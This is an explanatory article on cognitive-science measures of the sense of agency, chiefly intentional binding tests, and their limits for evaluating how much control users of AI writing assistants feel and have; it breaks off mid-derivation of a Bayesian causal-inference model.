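# Using cognitive science measures of sense of agency to evaluate AI assistants

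## What it means to ask whether users feel in control

Sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. Cognitive scientists have developed several ways to measure it, and have mostly studied it in the laboratory with people who press a key and hear a tone. Agency is less clear-cut when people use AI assistants, because an assistant can supply the words, and sometimes the choice, that go out under a person's name. People who evaluate assistants often ask whether users still feel in control, but it takes separate evidence to show whether users are in control.

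Suppose a woman asks an assistant to draft a reply declining an invitation to a colleague's dinner on Friday. A few seconds later, it produces four polite sentences citing a busy week and proposing lunch some other time. She changes two words and presses send.

The woman caused the reply, since there would be no message without her request and her key press. Whether she controlled it is less obvious, because a person can cause something without controlling it. Bonicalzi and Haggard (2019), in *From Freedom From to Freedom To*, give the example of Bill, who hides in a tree to shoot Joe, grows so nervous at the thought that he falls out, and shoots Joe by accident. Bill's wish led to the shot, but he had no control over it. The woman had more control than Bill because she could have rewritten or deleted any line, though she changed only two words. She decided to decline, but she didn't decide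 to propose lunch and merely left that line in. Psychologists use *psychological ownership* for the feeling that a piece of work is one's own, whoever produced it. She may well feel this about the reply, even while telling anyone who asks that the assistant wrote it.

We can also ask whether the reply would have been different if the assistant had favoured another answer. She would probably still have refused, since she had settled on that before she opened the assistant, but the lunch would probably have changed. Suppose instead that she types only "What should I say to this?" and gets the same draft. She makes the same two edits, presses the same key and sends the same message, but a draft that accepted the invitation might have led her to accept. She cannot tell in hindsight whether it would have, because she saw only one draft.

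### Felt and actual agency

*Felt agency* means the sense of agency. *Actual agency* is how far a decision or result really depends on the person's own goals and judgment, whatever the person feels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly distinguishes the experience of agency from the facts about who did what. For assistants, actual agency depends on more than who did what. The woman pressed send in both versions of the case, but her judgment may have mattered far less in the second. Bonicalzi and Haggard distinguish a subjective and an objective side of agency. They treat intentional action as a matter of degree and look for it in autonomy, control, and how flexibly a person combines the different influences on their actions.

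Felt and actual agency can differ in either direction. Some people feel agency they lack. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, describes how the sociologist Henslin watched St. Louis cab drivers play dice in the 1960s and saw them throw harder when they needed a high number and more gently when they needed a low one. Moore also gives the example of placebo buttons, such as those at pedestrian crossings where the lights run on a timer. Most people who press one never notice that it does nothing.

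People can also make the opposite error and do something without feeling that they did it. A well-known case in writing is the Ouija board, where players rest their hands together on a pointer that spells out answers, and many sincerely report that they did not move it. Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018), in *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, fitted eye trackers to 40 volunteers at a Ouija conference. Participants were 37.9% less likely to look at the next letter before the pointer reached it in an ordinary session than when they spelled "BALTIMORE" on purpose. The gap was still 21.3% for answers that made sense. Believers in the board tended to report that the pointer moved on its own, and sceptics that somebody had pushed it. Each player did only part of the pushing, so a player who denies moving the pointer is only partly wrong.

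Facilitated communication is a clearer case. In this discredited technique, a helper held the hand of a client with impaired communication over a keyboard, supposedly to help the client type. Andersen and colleagues describe a test in which experimenters put different questions to helper and client through headphones. The typed answers matched the helper's questions, which showed that helpers had been writing the messages and crediting them to someone else. Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow reproduced the pattern in *Clever Hands* with volunteers who answered questions on another person's behalf. The volunteers could draw on their own knowledge and still attribute the answers to the other person.

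Either error could occur when someone uses an assistant. The woman who sent a lightly edited draft may feel that she composed it. Someone else may specify every point, reject four drafts, and feel that the machine wrote the letter, although they made every decision in it. A rating of felt control therefore cannot replace a measurement of actual agency.

### The feeling, the judgment and the three levels

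Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss divide felt agency into two parts in *The experience of agency* (2013), restating a distinction from their 2008 work. The *feeling of agency* occurs when a person automatically registers being the agent, which needs no concepts or reflection. Moore describes it as a "background buzz" of control. The *judgment of agency* is a belief about who did something, based on the feeling, context, background knowledge and social norms. While the woman types her request, she has, at most, the feeling. When the colleague replies "What a kind note, did you write that yourself?", she has to make a judgment.

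The feeling of agency and the judgment of agency can conflict. In Moore's example, something unexpected happens just after a person acts. The person does not feel that they caused it, but concludes that they must have because they are alone in the room. The woman could similarly conclude "I wrote that" because the reply came from her account and nobody else was there. A questionnaire that she fills in afterwards records her judgment, which may depend a good deal on such reasoning.

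A second distinction concerns what the person feels agency over. Kong (2026), in *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency*, proposes three levels:

- *Decision-level agency* is the experience of originating a choice or intention and committing to it. In the example it concerns declining, and separately the offer of lunch.
- *Action-level agency* is the experience of starting and controlling a movement. Here it concerns typing the request, changing the two words and pressing send.
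- *Outcome-level agency* is the experience of causing an effect in the world. Here it concerns the draft's appearance on the screen and the message's arrival with the colleague.

A person can have agency at one level without having it, or being sure of it, at another. Bonicalzi and Haggard mention a soldier in a firing squad who knows that he pulled the trigger but cannot know whether his rifle held the blank, so his outcome-level agency is in doubt but his action-level agency is not. Decision-level agency can occur without any movement, as when someone decides not to answer an invitation.

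Kong objects that most research on sense of agency concerns outcomes, some concerns movements, and almost none concerns decisions. She thinks this matters for generative AI because an assistant can shape a user's intention before the user acts. A user who knows they pressed a button can still be mistaken about who formed the intention to press it. Kong predicts that AI suggestions will lower people's ratings of their agency over decisions but leave outcome-based measures unchanged, and she proposes an experiment to test this hypothesis. The prediction also seems to assume that users notice the influence, since a user who takes up a suggestion without noticing its effect might rate the decision as entirely their own.

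### Where the experience comes from

Whether users would notice depends partly on how the experience arises. One influential account, the *comparator model*, starts from the control of movement. Applied to the woman typing her own thank-you, it runs as follows:

1. She intends to type "Thanks", and her motor system issues a command to press T.
2. A copy of the command, the *efference copy*, goes to an internal model of her hand and the keyboard.
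3. The internal model predicts the feedback: the finger goes down, the key gives, a T appears.
4. The real feedback arrives, and the comparator takes the difference between it and the prediction.
5. If the difference is zero, she experiences the event as her own doing. If a difference remains, she experiences it as having some other cause.

Now she presses Enter to submit her request, and the assistant's draft appears. The command to press Enter allows a prediction of the press and, with practice, of some text arriving, but not of the wording. So the model implies agency over the press and over the fact that a draft came up, but little or none over the sentences in it, except where they match what she expected. Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014), in *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, cite an experiment by Sato and Yasuda in which people felt a false sense of agency for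 an event they had not produced, because it matched their prediction. By the same logic, an autocomplete suggestion that matches the word the woman was about to type should feel more like her own typing than a better word she had not thought of.

It is doubtful how far the comparator model applies. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018) argue in *Sense of Agency for Movements* that it grew out of experiments on the immediate sensory consequences of movement, whereas standard agency experiments study events in the environment. Text appearing on a screen is also an event in the environment. A more basic difficulty, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that the comparator's output is zero when prediction and feedback match, and it is unclear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience of control. In *The feeling of agency hypothesis*, Grünbaum (2015) doubts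 that the usual experiments show that motor comparison produces any distinctive feeling.

The *cue integration* account keeps the motor prediction but demotes it to one source of evidence among several. Other cues include what the person sees, what they were thinking beforehand, who else was present, and whether the result was welcome. Moore and Fletcher (2012), in *Sense of agency in health and disease*, borrow the mathematics from research on perception, where people judge an object's size by combining sight and touch. Each cue *i* gives an estimate *ŝᵢ* with a variance *σᵢ²*, which measures how noisy the cue is, and the combined estimate is

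ŝ = Σᵢ wᵢ ŝᵢ, where wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / Σⱼ (1/σⱼ²).

A noisy cue thus gets a small weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that motor signals have a variance of 1 and contextual cues a variance of 4. The weights are then 0.8 and 0.2, and motor signals dominate. If the motor signals become so uninformative that their variance rises to 16, the weights swap to 0.2 and 0.8. Beliefs enter through Bayes' rule, as a prior probability *p*(A) that one is the agent:

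p(A | cues) ∝ p(cues | A) × p(A).

This predicts something different from the comparator model about the assistant's draft. The woman's motor signals carry almost no information about who chose the words, so her sense of having written them should depend on context and belief. She may feel that she wrote the draft if she thinks of the assistant as a kind of spellchecker and the text expresses what she meant, but she may not if the screen labels it "Written by AI", even though her contribution is the same in both cases. Belief alone seems able to change the sense of agency. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Desantis and colleagues in which people showed less agency, on an implicit measure, over effects of their own actions when they believed that someone else had caused those effects.

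The finding closest to the invitation case is *choice blindness*. Experimenters hand participants an option they did not choose, and participants accept it and explain why they chose it. Moore and Fletcher think the option in front of the person outweighs the internal trace of the choice they made, and they expect people with a stronger internal trace to be harder to fool. That would fit the difference between the woman who had already resolved to decline and the one who asked what to say, though nobody in the choice blindness experiments was using an assistant. Moore and Fletcher concede that the evidence for cue integration is indirect. A more direct test would vary the reliability of two cues independently.

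Cue integration is the more useful of the two accounts for AI writing because it covers cues unrelated to movement. But it is also easier to fit to any result after the fact, unless the researcher says beforehand which cues are reliable.

### What the measures can reach

Researchers have three kinds of measures of agency: judgments of timing, rating scales, and questions about authorship. Timing judgments are *implicit* measures because researchers infer agency from them, mainly through *intentional binding*, the tendency to judge an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. Rating scales and authorship questions are *explicit* measures because participants report their agency directly. Moore warns that explicit measures are open to demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants.

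| Family | What the person does | Level it can reach | In the invitation example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing judgments | Judges when an action and its effect occurred, or how far apart they were | The link from action to outcome, usually within about a second | The press of "send" and the sound that follows |
| Rating scales | Rates how much control or causation they felt | Whichever level the item names | "I decided what this reply says"; "I caused it to be sent" |
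| Authorship and ownership questions | Says who produced a text, idea or decision, or whether it feels like their own | Outcome, for the text; decision, for the choice | "Who wrote this reply?"; "Who decided to propose lunch?" |

Timing judgments come closest to measuring the feeling of agency, which, according to *How aging shapes our sense of agency* (2024), researchers can measure only indirectly. These judgments also reflect decisions only indirectly. Binding shrinks when someone coerces a person into acting, so it is sensitive to something about choice, but it can't distinguish the decision to decline from the decision to propose lunch. Limerick and colleagues add that the method suits interactions that last a fraction of a second and may suit longer ones less well. It may therefore work less well for a draft that takes several seconds to arrive.

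A rating can measure how much control people felt over a decision if the question names that decision. "How much in control did you feel?" does not name one, so the woman could answer it truthfully while thinking only of the keyboard. A question about authorship is more specific about the text, but it can miss the choice behind it. "The assistant wrote it" is a correct answer whether or not the user had already made up her mind. To learn whether the assistant changed the answer to the invitation, a researcher has to show comparable people a draft that accepts it and see what they send.

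## How to run an intentional binding test

In an intentional binding test, people report when two events happened, usually a key press and a tone. They do this first with each event on its own, and then with the press triggering the tone. When the press triggers the tone, people on average judge the press to be later and the tone earlier than when each occurs alone. The size of these two shifts measures binding. Some researchers doubt that intention causes the effect and call it *temporal binding*, but the procedure is the same.

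### The original experiment

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002) introduced the test in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, a study of nine volunteers. They adapted a clock task that Benjamin Libet had used to study when people become aware of an intention to move (Wolpe and Rowe, 2014, *Beyond the "urge to move"*). Volunteers watched a clock face on a computer screen, with a single hand that went round once every 2,560 ms, and afterwards reported where the hand had pointed when a particular event happened.

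In the baseline blocks, only one event happened per trial. It was one of the following:

- a key press, at a time the volunteer chose
- an involuntary twitch of the hand, which the experimenters caused with a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex
- a click from the same magnetic device, aimed at a part of the brain where it moved nothing
- a tone

In the other blocks, a tone came 250 ms after the press, twitch or click, and volunteers judged the time of either the first event or the tone. Each person did ten blocks of 40 trials. The table gives the average errors in milliseconds. A positive number means people judged the event to be later than it was. The average error for a tone on its own was +15 ms.

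| First event | Error for first event alone | Error for first event when a tone follows | Shift of first event | Error for the tone | Shift of the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +6 | +21 | +15 | −31 | −46 |
| Involuntary twitch | +83 | +56 | −27 | +46 | +31 |
| Click, no movement | +32 | +25 | −7 | +7 | −8 |

The voluntary press and its tone moved 61 ms closer together, whereas the twitch and its tone moved 58 ms apart. The gap between click and tone hardly changed. The twitch is the most informative comparison because it was also a hand movement followed by a tone 250 ms later, so that sequence alone was not enough to produce the effect. Nine people is a small sample, though, and the difference in pattern had a p-value of 0.022.

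Haggard and colleagues then varied the delay with twelve new volunteers. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the perceived time of the tone shifted by −97 ms at a delay of 250 ms, −35 ms at 450 ms and −11 ms at 650 ms. When they mixed the three delays at random, the shifts were −32, +4 and +16 ms. So binding was weaker at longer delays, and weaker still when people couldn't predict the delay. Both effects complicate testing an assistant whose response times vary.

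### The clock method, trial by trial

Siebertz and Jansen (2025), who tested whether memory for positions on the clock explains binding, used a version that an evaluator could copy. A trial with both events runs as follows:

1. The hand starts from a random position and goes round once every 2,560 ms.
2. After the first revolution, the participant presses the space bar whenever they like.
3. A tone lasting 100 ms starts 250 ms after the press.
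4. The hand keeps moving for another 1,500 to 2,500 ms and the clock then disappears for a second.
5. The hand reappears in the wrong place, and the participant turns it with the mouse wheel to where it was at the press or at the tone. They know beforehand which of the two to report.

The full test has four conditions, in which participants judge the time of a press that has no effect, a press that causes a tone, a tone that comes by itself, or a tone that follows a press. Siebertz and Jansen ran 28 trials of each condition and varied the order of conditions between participants. At about ten seconds a trial, the full test takes roughly 20 minutes.

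The computer converts positions into times. One degree of rotation is 2,560/360, or about 7.1 ms. The error on a trial is

e = judged time − actual time,

and, with ē for the average error in a condition, the two shifts are

action binding = ē(press, tone follows) − ē(press alone)

outcome binding = ē(tone, after press) − ē(tone alone).

In an invented example, a participant judges her press to be 5 ms later than it was when it has no effect, and 20 ms later when it causes a tone. Her action binding is 20 − 5 = +15 ms. She judges a lone tone 15 ms late, but a tone after her own press 50 ms early, so her outcome binding is −50 − 15 = −65 ms. The total compression is action binding minus outcome binding, 15 − (−65) = 80 ms.

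Calculating total binding from the judged gap gives the same result. With a real delay of 250 ms, her baseline errors would put the two events 250 + 15 − 5 = 260 ms apart. Her judgments when the press causes the tone put them 250 − 50 − 20 = 180 ms apart, which is 80 ms less. Some papers, including Siebertz and Jansen's, reverse the sign of outcome binding so that a positive number always means more binding. Anyone comparing results across papers should check which sign convention each one uses first.

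Her action binding of 15 ms corresponds to about two degrees on the clock, a third of the distance between two minute marks, so small details of the procedure can matter. *Decoding time from space*, a review by Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), points out that a key press takes time, and that people report an earlier time if told to report its start instead of its end. Most studies don't specify which to report. *Examining the effect of Libet clock stimulus parameters on temporal binding* (Ivanof, Terhune and colleagues, 2022) found more binding with a faster clock, but no clear effect of the markings or the length of the hand. An evaluator should fix the clock speed and the wording of the instructions before collecting data.

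The subtraction removes any bias that is equal in both conditions, including constant equipment delays. Muth, Wirth and Kunde (2020), in *Temporal binding past the Libet clock*, put the delay at up to 8 ms for a USB keyboard and up to 16 ms for the touchscreens they used. Either delay is tolerable if participants use the same device throughout. But the subtraction can't remove a bias that differs between conditions. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made fewer eye movements towards the clock hand just before a tone they had caused than before a tone that came by itself.

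### Estimating or reproducing the interval

A simpler approach is to ask how long the gap was. In *interval estimation*, the participant presses a key, something happens, and the participant gives the delay in milliseconds. In *interval reproduction*, they show the delay instead, by holding a key down for the same length of time or by pressing it twice. Both methods need a control condition with the same delay but no action by the participant. The formula is then

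binding = average judged interval in the control − average judged interval after one's own press.

Suppose the real delay is 700 ms, and a participant estimates it at 680 ms on average when watching and 620 ms when pressing. Her binding is the difference, 60 ms. If she reproduces the two intervals as 720 and 670 ms, her binding is 50 ms. Neither result shows whether the press seemed later or the effect seemed earlier.

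Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) ran both methods online in *Method matters*. In two groups, participants pressed the space bar, and a button on the screen went down 200 to 2,600 ms later. One group typed an estimate of the delay between 0 and 3,000 ms, while the other pressed the space bar twice to copy it. Two control groups watched a drawn hand press a button, which then turned green, and judged the delay between the press and the color change, each using one of the same two methods. Everybody did 5 practice trials and 60 real ones.

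The two methods gave different results. Judgments differed between acting and watching at 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800 ms with estimation, but only at 200 ms with reproduction. The differences were also the reverse of intentional binding, because people judged the intervals to be shorter when they watched. Silver and colleagues suspect their control condition, in which the drawn button went down instantly. People who moved their own finger may have counted from the start of the movement, or even from the decision to move. A better control would show a movement that takes as long as a real press. The instant press might explain the reversed direction, but it doesn't easily explain why the methods gave different results, since both groups had the same control condition.

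Reproduction is also inaccurate for short delays because starting and stopping a movement takes time. Participants greatly overshot the 200 ms interval. Estimation avoids this problem, and Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) note in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* that it demands less of participants and also suits tasks with continuous action.

Both interval methods leave the screen free because they don't need a clock. Muth and colleagues replaced the clock with a voice so that they could keep the screen free and still measure the action and outcome shifts separately. Participants heard a repeating sequence of five spoken letters while they moved a cursor with arrow keys on a tablet. They then marked on a scale of letters when they had pressed the key or when the cursor had moved. Han and colleagues report that most of these four experiments found binding.

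| Method | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Separates the two shifts; most widely used | Needs four conditions; participants have to watch the clock |
| Spoken letters | Separates the two shifts; leaves the eyes free | Needs four conditions; competes with other sounds; few studies so far |
| Interval estimation | Needs two conditions; no clock; usable with continuous action | Gives only the total; depends heavily on the control condition |
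| Interval reproduction | Needs two conditions; no clock; no numbers to guess | Gives only the total; overshoots short delays |

The methods for measuring binding aren't interchangeable. Siebertz and Jansen (2022), in *Diverging implicit measurement of sense of agency*, tested the same people with the clock method and interval estimation, in samples of 46 and 36. Both measures were reliable, but people who showed strong binding on one did not tend to show it on the other. de Azevedo, Buehner and Cravo (2023), in *A comparison of temporal binding across different tasks*, found binding with the clock, estimation and reproduction. The only significant correlations were between estimation and reproduction, at 0.53 and 0.68 in two experiments. So the clock seems to measure something different from the interval methods. An evaluator who finds less binding with one assistant should report which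 method they used, and it would be unwise to compare the result in milliseconds with results from another method.

### Effect sizes, samples and reliability

Siebertz and Jansen (2025) summarise earlier clock studies as finding action binding of about 10 to 20 ms and outcome binding of about 40 to 90 ms. Their 104 participants averaged 17.8 ms for action binding and 90.8 ms for outcome binding. The two shifts were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.03), so it makes sense to report each one as well as the total.

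Muth and colleagues calculated that 41 people give an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized action shift (0.4 standard deviations). That figure fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test needs about 52. But an evaluator usually wants to know whether binding is weaker with one assistant than with another, which takes more people. If binding is half as strong with one assistant as with the other, and people vary as much as they did in Siebertz and Jansen's sample, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes roughly 220 people per group for action binding and about 50 per group for outcome binding. These figures assume a separate group for each assistant. Testing everyone with both assistants usually needs fewer people but doubles the session length.

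Reliability within a session is good. Siebertz and Jansen randomly split each person's trials into two halves, calculated binding from each half, and correlated the two scores across people. Over 5,000 splits, the average correlation, corrected for the halved number of trials, was 0.86 for action binding and 0.98 for outcome binding.

Reliability from one session to another is worse. de Azevedo and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation,

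ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between sessions + error variance),

which is 1 if people's scores differ from each other but never change between sessions. The best value for any method in their first experiment, with two sessions, was 0.54. In the second experiment, they averaged sets of three sessions and got values above 0.7. Their fuller account, *Temporal binding* (2025), still describes reliability between sessions as poor. A study that tests users before and after a month with an assistant should therefore plan several sessions at each end, and a control group that doesn't use the assistant.

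The test can't show how much agency a single user feels. In *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, Saad, Musolino and Hemmer found that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another had at least one shift in the wrong direction. Some of this is noise. In the 2002 experiment, judgments of the key press varied by about 60 ms from trial to trial, so even 40 trials per condition leave an uncertainty of about 14 ms in one person's action binding, nearly as much as the average effect. But noise probably doesn't explain all of it. The reliable scores in Siebertz and Jansen's sample varied so much between people that, if they followed a bell curve, about three in ten participants had negative action binding. Those people probably still felt some agency when they pressed the space bar.

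Researchers should decide on exclusion rules beforehand, because these can remove a lot of data. Siebertz and Jansen dropped trials with an error at least three standard deviations from the participant's own average in that condition. They also dropped nine of 122 participants who were as far from the group average. Silver and colleagues excluded people whose median judgment was below 500 ms, people whose judgments hardly followed the real intervals, and people who lost more than a quarter of their trials as outliers. These rules reduced the sample from 210 participants to 136.

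Those losses partly reflect online testing, where nobody can see whether a participant is paying attention. The clock has done better online than the interval methods did in Silver's study. Galang, Malik and colleagues (2021) found both shifts in online participants and released their clock as a free plugin for jsPsych, a toolkit for browser experiments. Cubillas, Landáburu and Matute (2020), in *Methodological Factors Involved in the Study of Temporal Binding*, used the free program Labclock Web with unpaid, anonymous volunteers. They ran only 10 trials per condition, partly because bored volunteers leave. They replaced the silent baseline with a tone immediately after the press, so people got feedback in both conditions. The 37 people they kept judged their press to be 25 ms later when the tone followed after 100 ms than when it followed immediately. So a short online test can detect action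 binding in a group, though this experiment didn't measure outcome binding.

### Which assistant tasks fit the method

The procedures above demand five things of a task:

- **A discrete action.** The computer must be able to log a single moment, such as a key press.
- **One clear effect.** It needs a sharp onset and must not be one of several things that happen at once.
- **A short, controlled delay.** For the clock, 250 ms is standard. de Azevedo and colleagues used intervals of 500 to 1,500 ms for estimation, but a study of touch-free actions, *Common Intentional Binding Effects across Diverse Sensory Modalities in Touch-free Voluntary Actions*, found binding by estimation at 250 ms and none at 550 or 850 ms. Under a second is the safer choice.
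- **Many repetitions.** Ten per condition is about the lowest number with published support, and 28 to 40 is more usual.
- **A believable control.** For the clock, the action must sometimes have no effect and the effect must sometimes come without the action.

Accepting an inline completion comes closest to the standard task. The editor shows a suggested phrase in grey, and the writer presses Tab to add it to the text. This is a discrete action that a writer may repeat dozens of times in a session. However, the phrase usually goes in almost at once, so the researcher would have to add a delay of perhaps 250 ms. The insertion is also hard to notice because the words are already on the screen, so a change of colour or a short sound would mark it more clearly. Since writers have to look at the text, spoken letters or interval estimation would suit the task better than a clock, although a voice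 reciting letters may well disturb the writer. In some control trials, pressing Tab would do nothing, and in others a phrase would go in without a key press.

Even then, the writer has to stop after each tested completion to make a judgment. Wen and colleagues object to using binding to study driving for the same reason, because the measure interrupts the activity it is supposed to assess. A researcher could use short, prepared sentences instead of a real writing task, but would learn less about ordinary writing.

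Sending a prompt and waiting for a reply is poorly suited to an intentional binding test. Pressing Enter is a discrete action, but several effects follow it. The user's message moves up the screen, an indicator shows that the assistant is working, and then the reply arrives, often a few words at a time. A researcher could time the first word of the reply, but the wait may last several seconds and vary between prompts. In the 2002 experiment, unpredictable delays weakened binding even when they were shorter than one second. The test also needs many trials. Four conditions of 28 trials make 112, which would take almost two hours at a minute each. A researcher could instead use canned replies that always appear after 250 ms, but this would test a different experience from waiting for an answer.

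The method fails when an agent works alone for an hour, taking many steps between the user's single instruction and the result. The clock hand would go round about 1,400 times in that hour, and participants report only where it pointed, so they cannot indicate which revolution they mean. They could estimate the interval in minutes instead, but an error of five minutes might come from boredom or a cup of coffee. It would also be hard to repeat an hour-long trial 28 times.

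A researcher could break the work into smaller actions, such as pressing "Approve" and seeing a confirmation. This may also work for sequences of several steps, since Muth's dissertation reproduced temporal binding in such sequences with the spoken letters, though the implicit and explicit measures gave diverging results. But binding between pressing "Approve" and seeing the confirmation wouldn't measure the user's sense of agency over the rest of the work.

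## Whether intentional binding measures agency

Suppose an evaluator measures binding while people press Tab to accept phrases from two writing assistants, and finds 80 ms with assistant A and 50 ms with assistant B. Concluding that users feel more agency with A requires two assumptions, that only the intention behind the press could have produced the extra 30 ms and that binding rises and falls with the agency people feel. Concluding that A also leaves more of the choice to the user requires a third, that binding also depends on who made the decision. There is strong evidence against the first assumption, and the other two are doubtful.

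### Binding without intention

In the 2002 experiment, participants perceived a voluntary key press and its tone as closer together in time than they were, and an involuntary twitch and the tone that followed as further apart. This suggested that intention matters, but the key press caused the tone, whereas the twitch only came before it. Buehner (2015), in *Awareness of voluntary and involuntary causal actions and their outcomes*, objected that the experiment had confounded agency with causality. He repeated it with a machine that made the participant's key press for them, so that the involuntary movement also caused the tone. Participants then perceived the involuntary press and its tone as slightly closer together than they were, though the effect was smaller than with a voluntary press.

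Buehner had already tested a cause that involved no human movement. In *Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future* (2012), participants had to press a button exactly when they expected a light to flash. The flash came 500, 900 or 1,300 ms after one of three events: a signal light, the participant's own press of another button, or a machine's press of that other button. The machine stood apart from the rest of the equipment and supposedly worked by itself, but the experimenter controlled it with a remote in his pocket. The table shows how many milliseconds early (−) or late (+) participants expected the flash.

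| What came before the flash | Experiment 1 (46 people) | Experiment 2 (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Signal light | +6 | −11 |
| Participant's own press | −27 | −29 |
| Machine's press | −36 | −45 |

People expected a flash to come earlier when something caused it than when a light only signaled it. It made no significant difference whether the cause was a person or a machine. But the experiments measured when people expected an event, not how they judged the timing of events that had already happened.

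Suzuki, Lush and colleagues tested such judgments with a virtual hand in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (2019). Participants wore a headset and estimated the time between the press of a virtual button and a tone. They pressed the button themselves, watched a recording of the virtual hand pressing it while their real hand lay still, or saw the button go down with no hand near it. Binding was equally strong for the real and recorded presses, and weaker when the button moved by itself. But participants rated their sense of agency higher when they pressed the button themselves, according to NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a blog post by a member of the team.

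Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues suspected that the usual control conditions produce much of the effect (*Intentional Binding – Merely A Procedural Confound?*, 2023). In their first experiment, 40 people pressed a key, and a white shape turned yellow 300, 500 or 700 ms later. They then held down the space bar for as long as they thought the delay had lasted. In the control condition, they pressed nothing and reproduced the time between a shape's appearance and its change of colour. Their reproductions were 149 ms too short after their own key press and 79 ms too short when they only watched, so the binding effect was 70 ms.

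In the second experiment, 40 people pressed a key in the control condition too, but the shapes there had already been changing colour at random. The press triggered one last change, which looked as random as the others. The reproductions were 131 ms too short in the agency condition and 143 ms too short in the control, so the binding had disappeared. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by about 7 to 1, although the conditions did differ at the 300 ms delay. Participants still felt responsible for the colour change in the agency condition but not in the control. The ten with the lowest ratings in the control condition gave an average of 5% there and 90% in the agency condition, and even their time judgments did not differ significantly between the two.

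This also counts against Buehner's explanation, because people in the control condition did not think they had caused the last colour change. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest that people may perceive events as closer together in time whenever the events seem to belong to the same episode, such as a single trial.

Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, addressed another confound, predictability. People know when they are about to press a key, but a twitch usually surprises them. The team's 2023 preprint describes how they made the events similarly predictable. After a cross disappeared from the screen, participants pressed a key when they liked, had their finger pushed down on it by the experimenter, or heard a tone. Participants then estimated the time from that event to a later tone or, in another experiment, to a visual event.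 Voluntary presses did not produce shorter estimates than passive ones, but both produced shorter estimates than the external event. In the first experiment, the team found no difference with 24 participants, so they increased the sample to 44 to make sure they had not missed one. They did not preregister the study, and a technical error changed the timing of the external event for 12 people, though this did not affect the comparison between voluntary and passive presses.

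### How much intention may add

Some attempts to reproduce the virtual-hand result have failed. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding – Is it just causal binding?*, ran three versions of the experiment with 26 people each. The third was most like the original experiment because the recorded hand repeated the participant's own earlier movements. The table gives the average estimated interval in milliseconds, where a lower number means more binding.

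| Version | Own press | Recorded hand | No visible hand at the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays in blocks, standard recordings | 271 | 335 | 308 |
| Delays mixed, standard recordings | 315 | 351 | 346 |
| Delays mixed, participant's own recordings | 378 | 410 | 411 |

People's estimates of the delay were 64, 36 and 32 ms shorter for their own presses than for those of the recorded hand. Wiesing and Zimmermann had expected that the original experiment missed this difference because estimates drift towards the average delay when the delays vary at random. But the drift was about as strong when they presented the delays in blocks, so that explanation failed. They now suspect the original study's hand-tracking device, which may have made the recorded movements less precise.

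They conclude that intention rather than causality produces binding. Belief in a cause cannot easily explain their results, since the button caused the tone in all three conditions. But people who press a button also feel their hand move, unlike people who watch a recording. Kong's passive condition included that feeling, and the advantage of voluntary presses disappeared. Both sets of results would make sense if the sensation of moving shortens the judged interval, whoever starts the movement. *The developmental profile of temporal binding* has a similar problem. It found binding both when participants caused an event and when they watched the experimenter cause it. Their own actions produced more binding (odds ratio 1.26), but again they moved only in that condition.

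*My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (Mariano, Stanco and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that intention contributes to binding. Seventy people in two groups pressed a button to switch on a virtual light bulb, with either an active or a passive hand movement. Active movements produced more binding than passive ones, but only in the group whose virtual hands moved along with their real ones, and only when the bulb lit up after 200 ms, not after 400 or 600. Intention might therefore contribute under narrow conditions, but it was not enough by itself, because people in the other group meant to press the button just as much.

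People who respond to hypnotic suggestion can act on purpose and still experience the action as involuntary, and binding falls when this happens. The movement and its causal role stay the same, so this is some of the best evidence that binding has something to do with the experience of agency. But hypnosis might also change what people attend to.

Suzuki and colleagues don't rule out a contribution from intention either. They ask researchers to show an effect beyond what causal binding would produce by itself. In principle this takes a subtraction:

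part due to intention = binding with a voluntary action − binding with a matched involuntary action.

To isolate intention's contribution to binding, the involuntary action has to match the voluntary one in movement, touch, predictability and causal role. No published control does this perfectly. The results above suggest that intention contributes between zero and about 30 ms, with the 64 ms from Wiesing and Zimmermann's first version as an outlier. Kirsch and Kunde (2022) explain binding by the way the brain combines signals from the body with signals from outside it. In *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception*, they also consider intention's contribution small where it appears at all. Gutzeit and colleagues cite a review that put the whole binding effect in interval studies at about 0.3 standard deviations. If intention accounted for half of that, a researcher would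 need about 350 people, each tested in both conditions, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### The causal-inference account

If intention isn't the main cause of binding, something else must make people judge two events as closer together than they were. Buehner offers an explanation in the Association for Psychological Science press release *Causation Warps Our Perception of Time*. He points out that people more readily see a causal link between events that are close in time. By Bayes' rule the reverse should hold too, so people who know that one event caused another should expect the two to be close. Since our sense of time is imprecise, this expectation affects how far apart we judge the events to be.

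Tanaka (2024), in *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling*, tested a mathematical version. Let *τ*_A and *τ*_O be the times at which a person senses the action and the outcome, with variances *σ*_A² and *σ*_O². Let *μ* be the gap she expects between a cause and its effect, and *σ*_AO² the variance of that expectation. If she takes the tone to be the effect of her press, her best estimates are

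t_A = τ_A + (σ_A² / σ²) × (τ_O − τ_A − μ)

t_O = τ_O − (σ_O² / σ²) × (τ_O − τ_A − μ),

where σ² = σ_A² + σ_O² + σ_AO².

If she takes the events to be unrelated, she leaves both times as she sensed them. How likely she is to assume a causal link depends on what she believed beforehand and on how well the timing fits:

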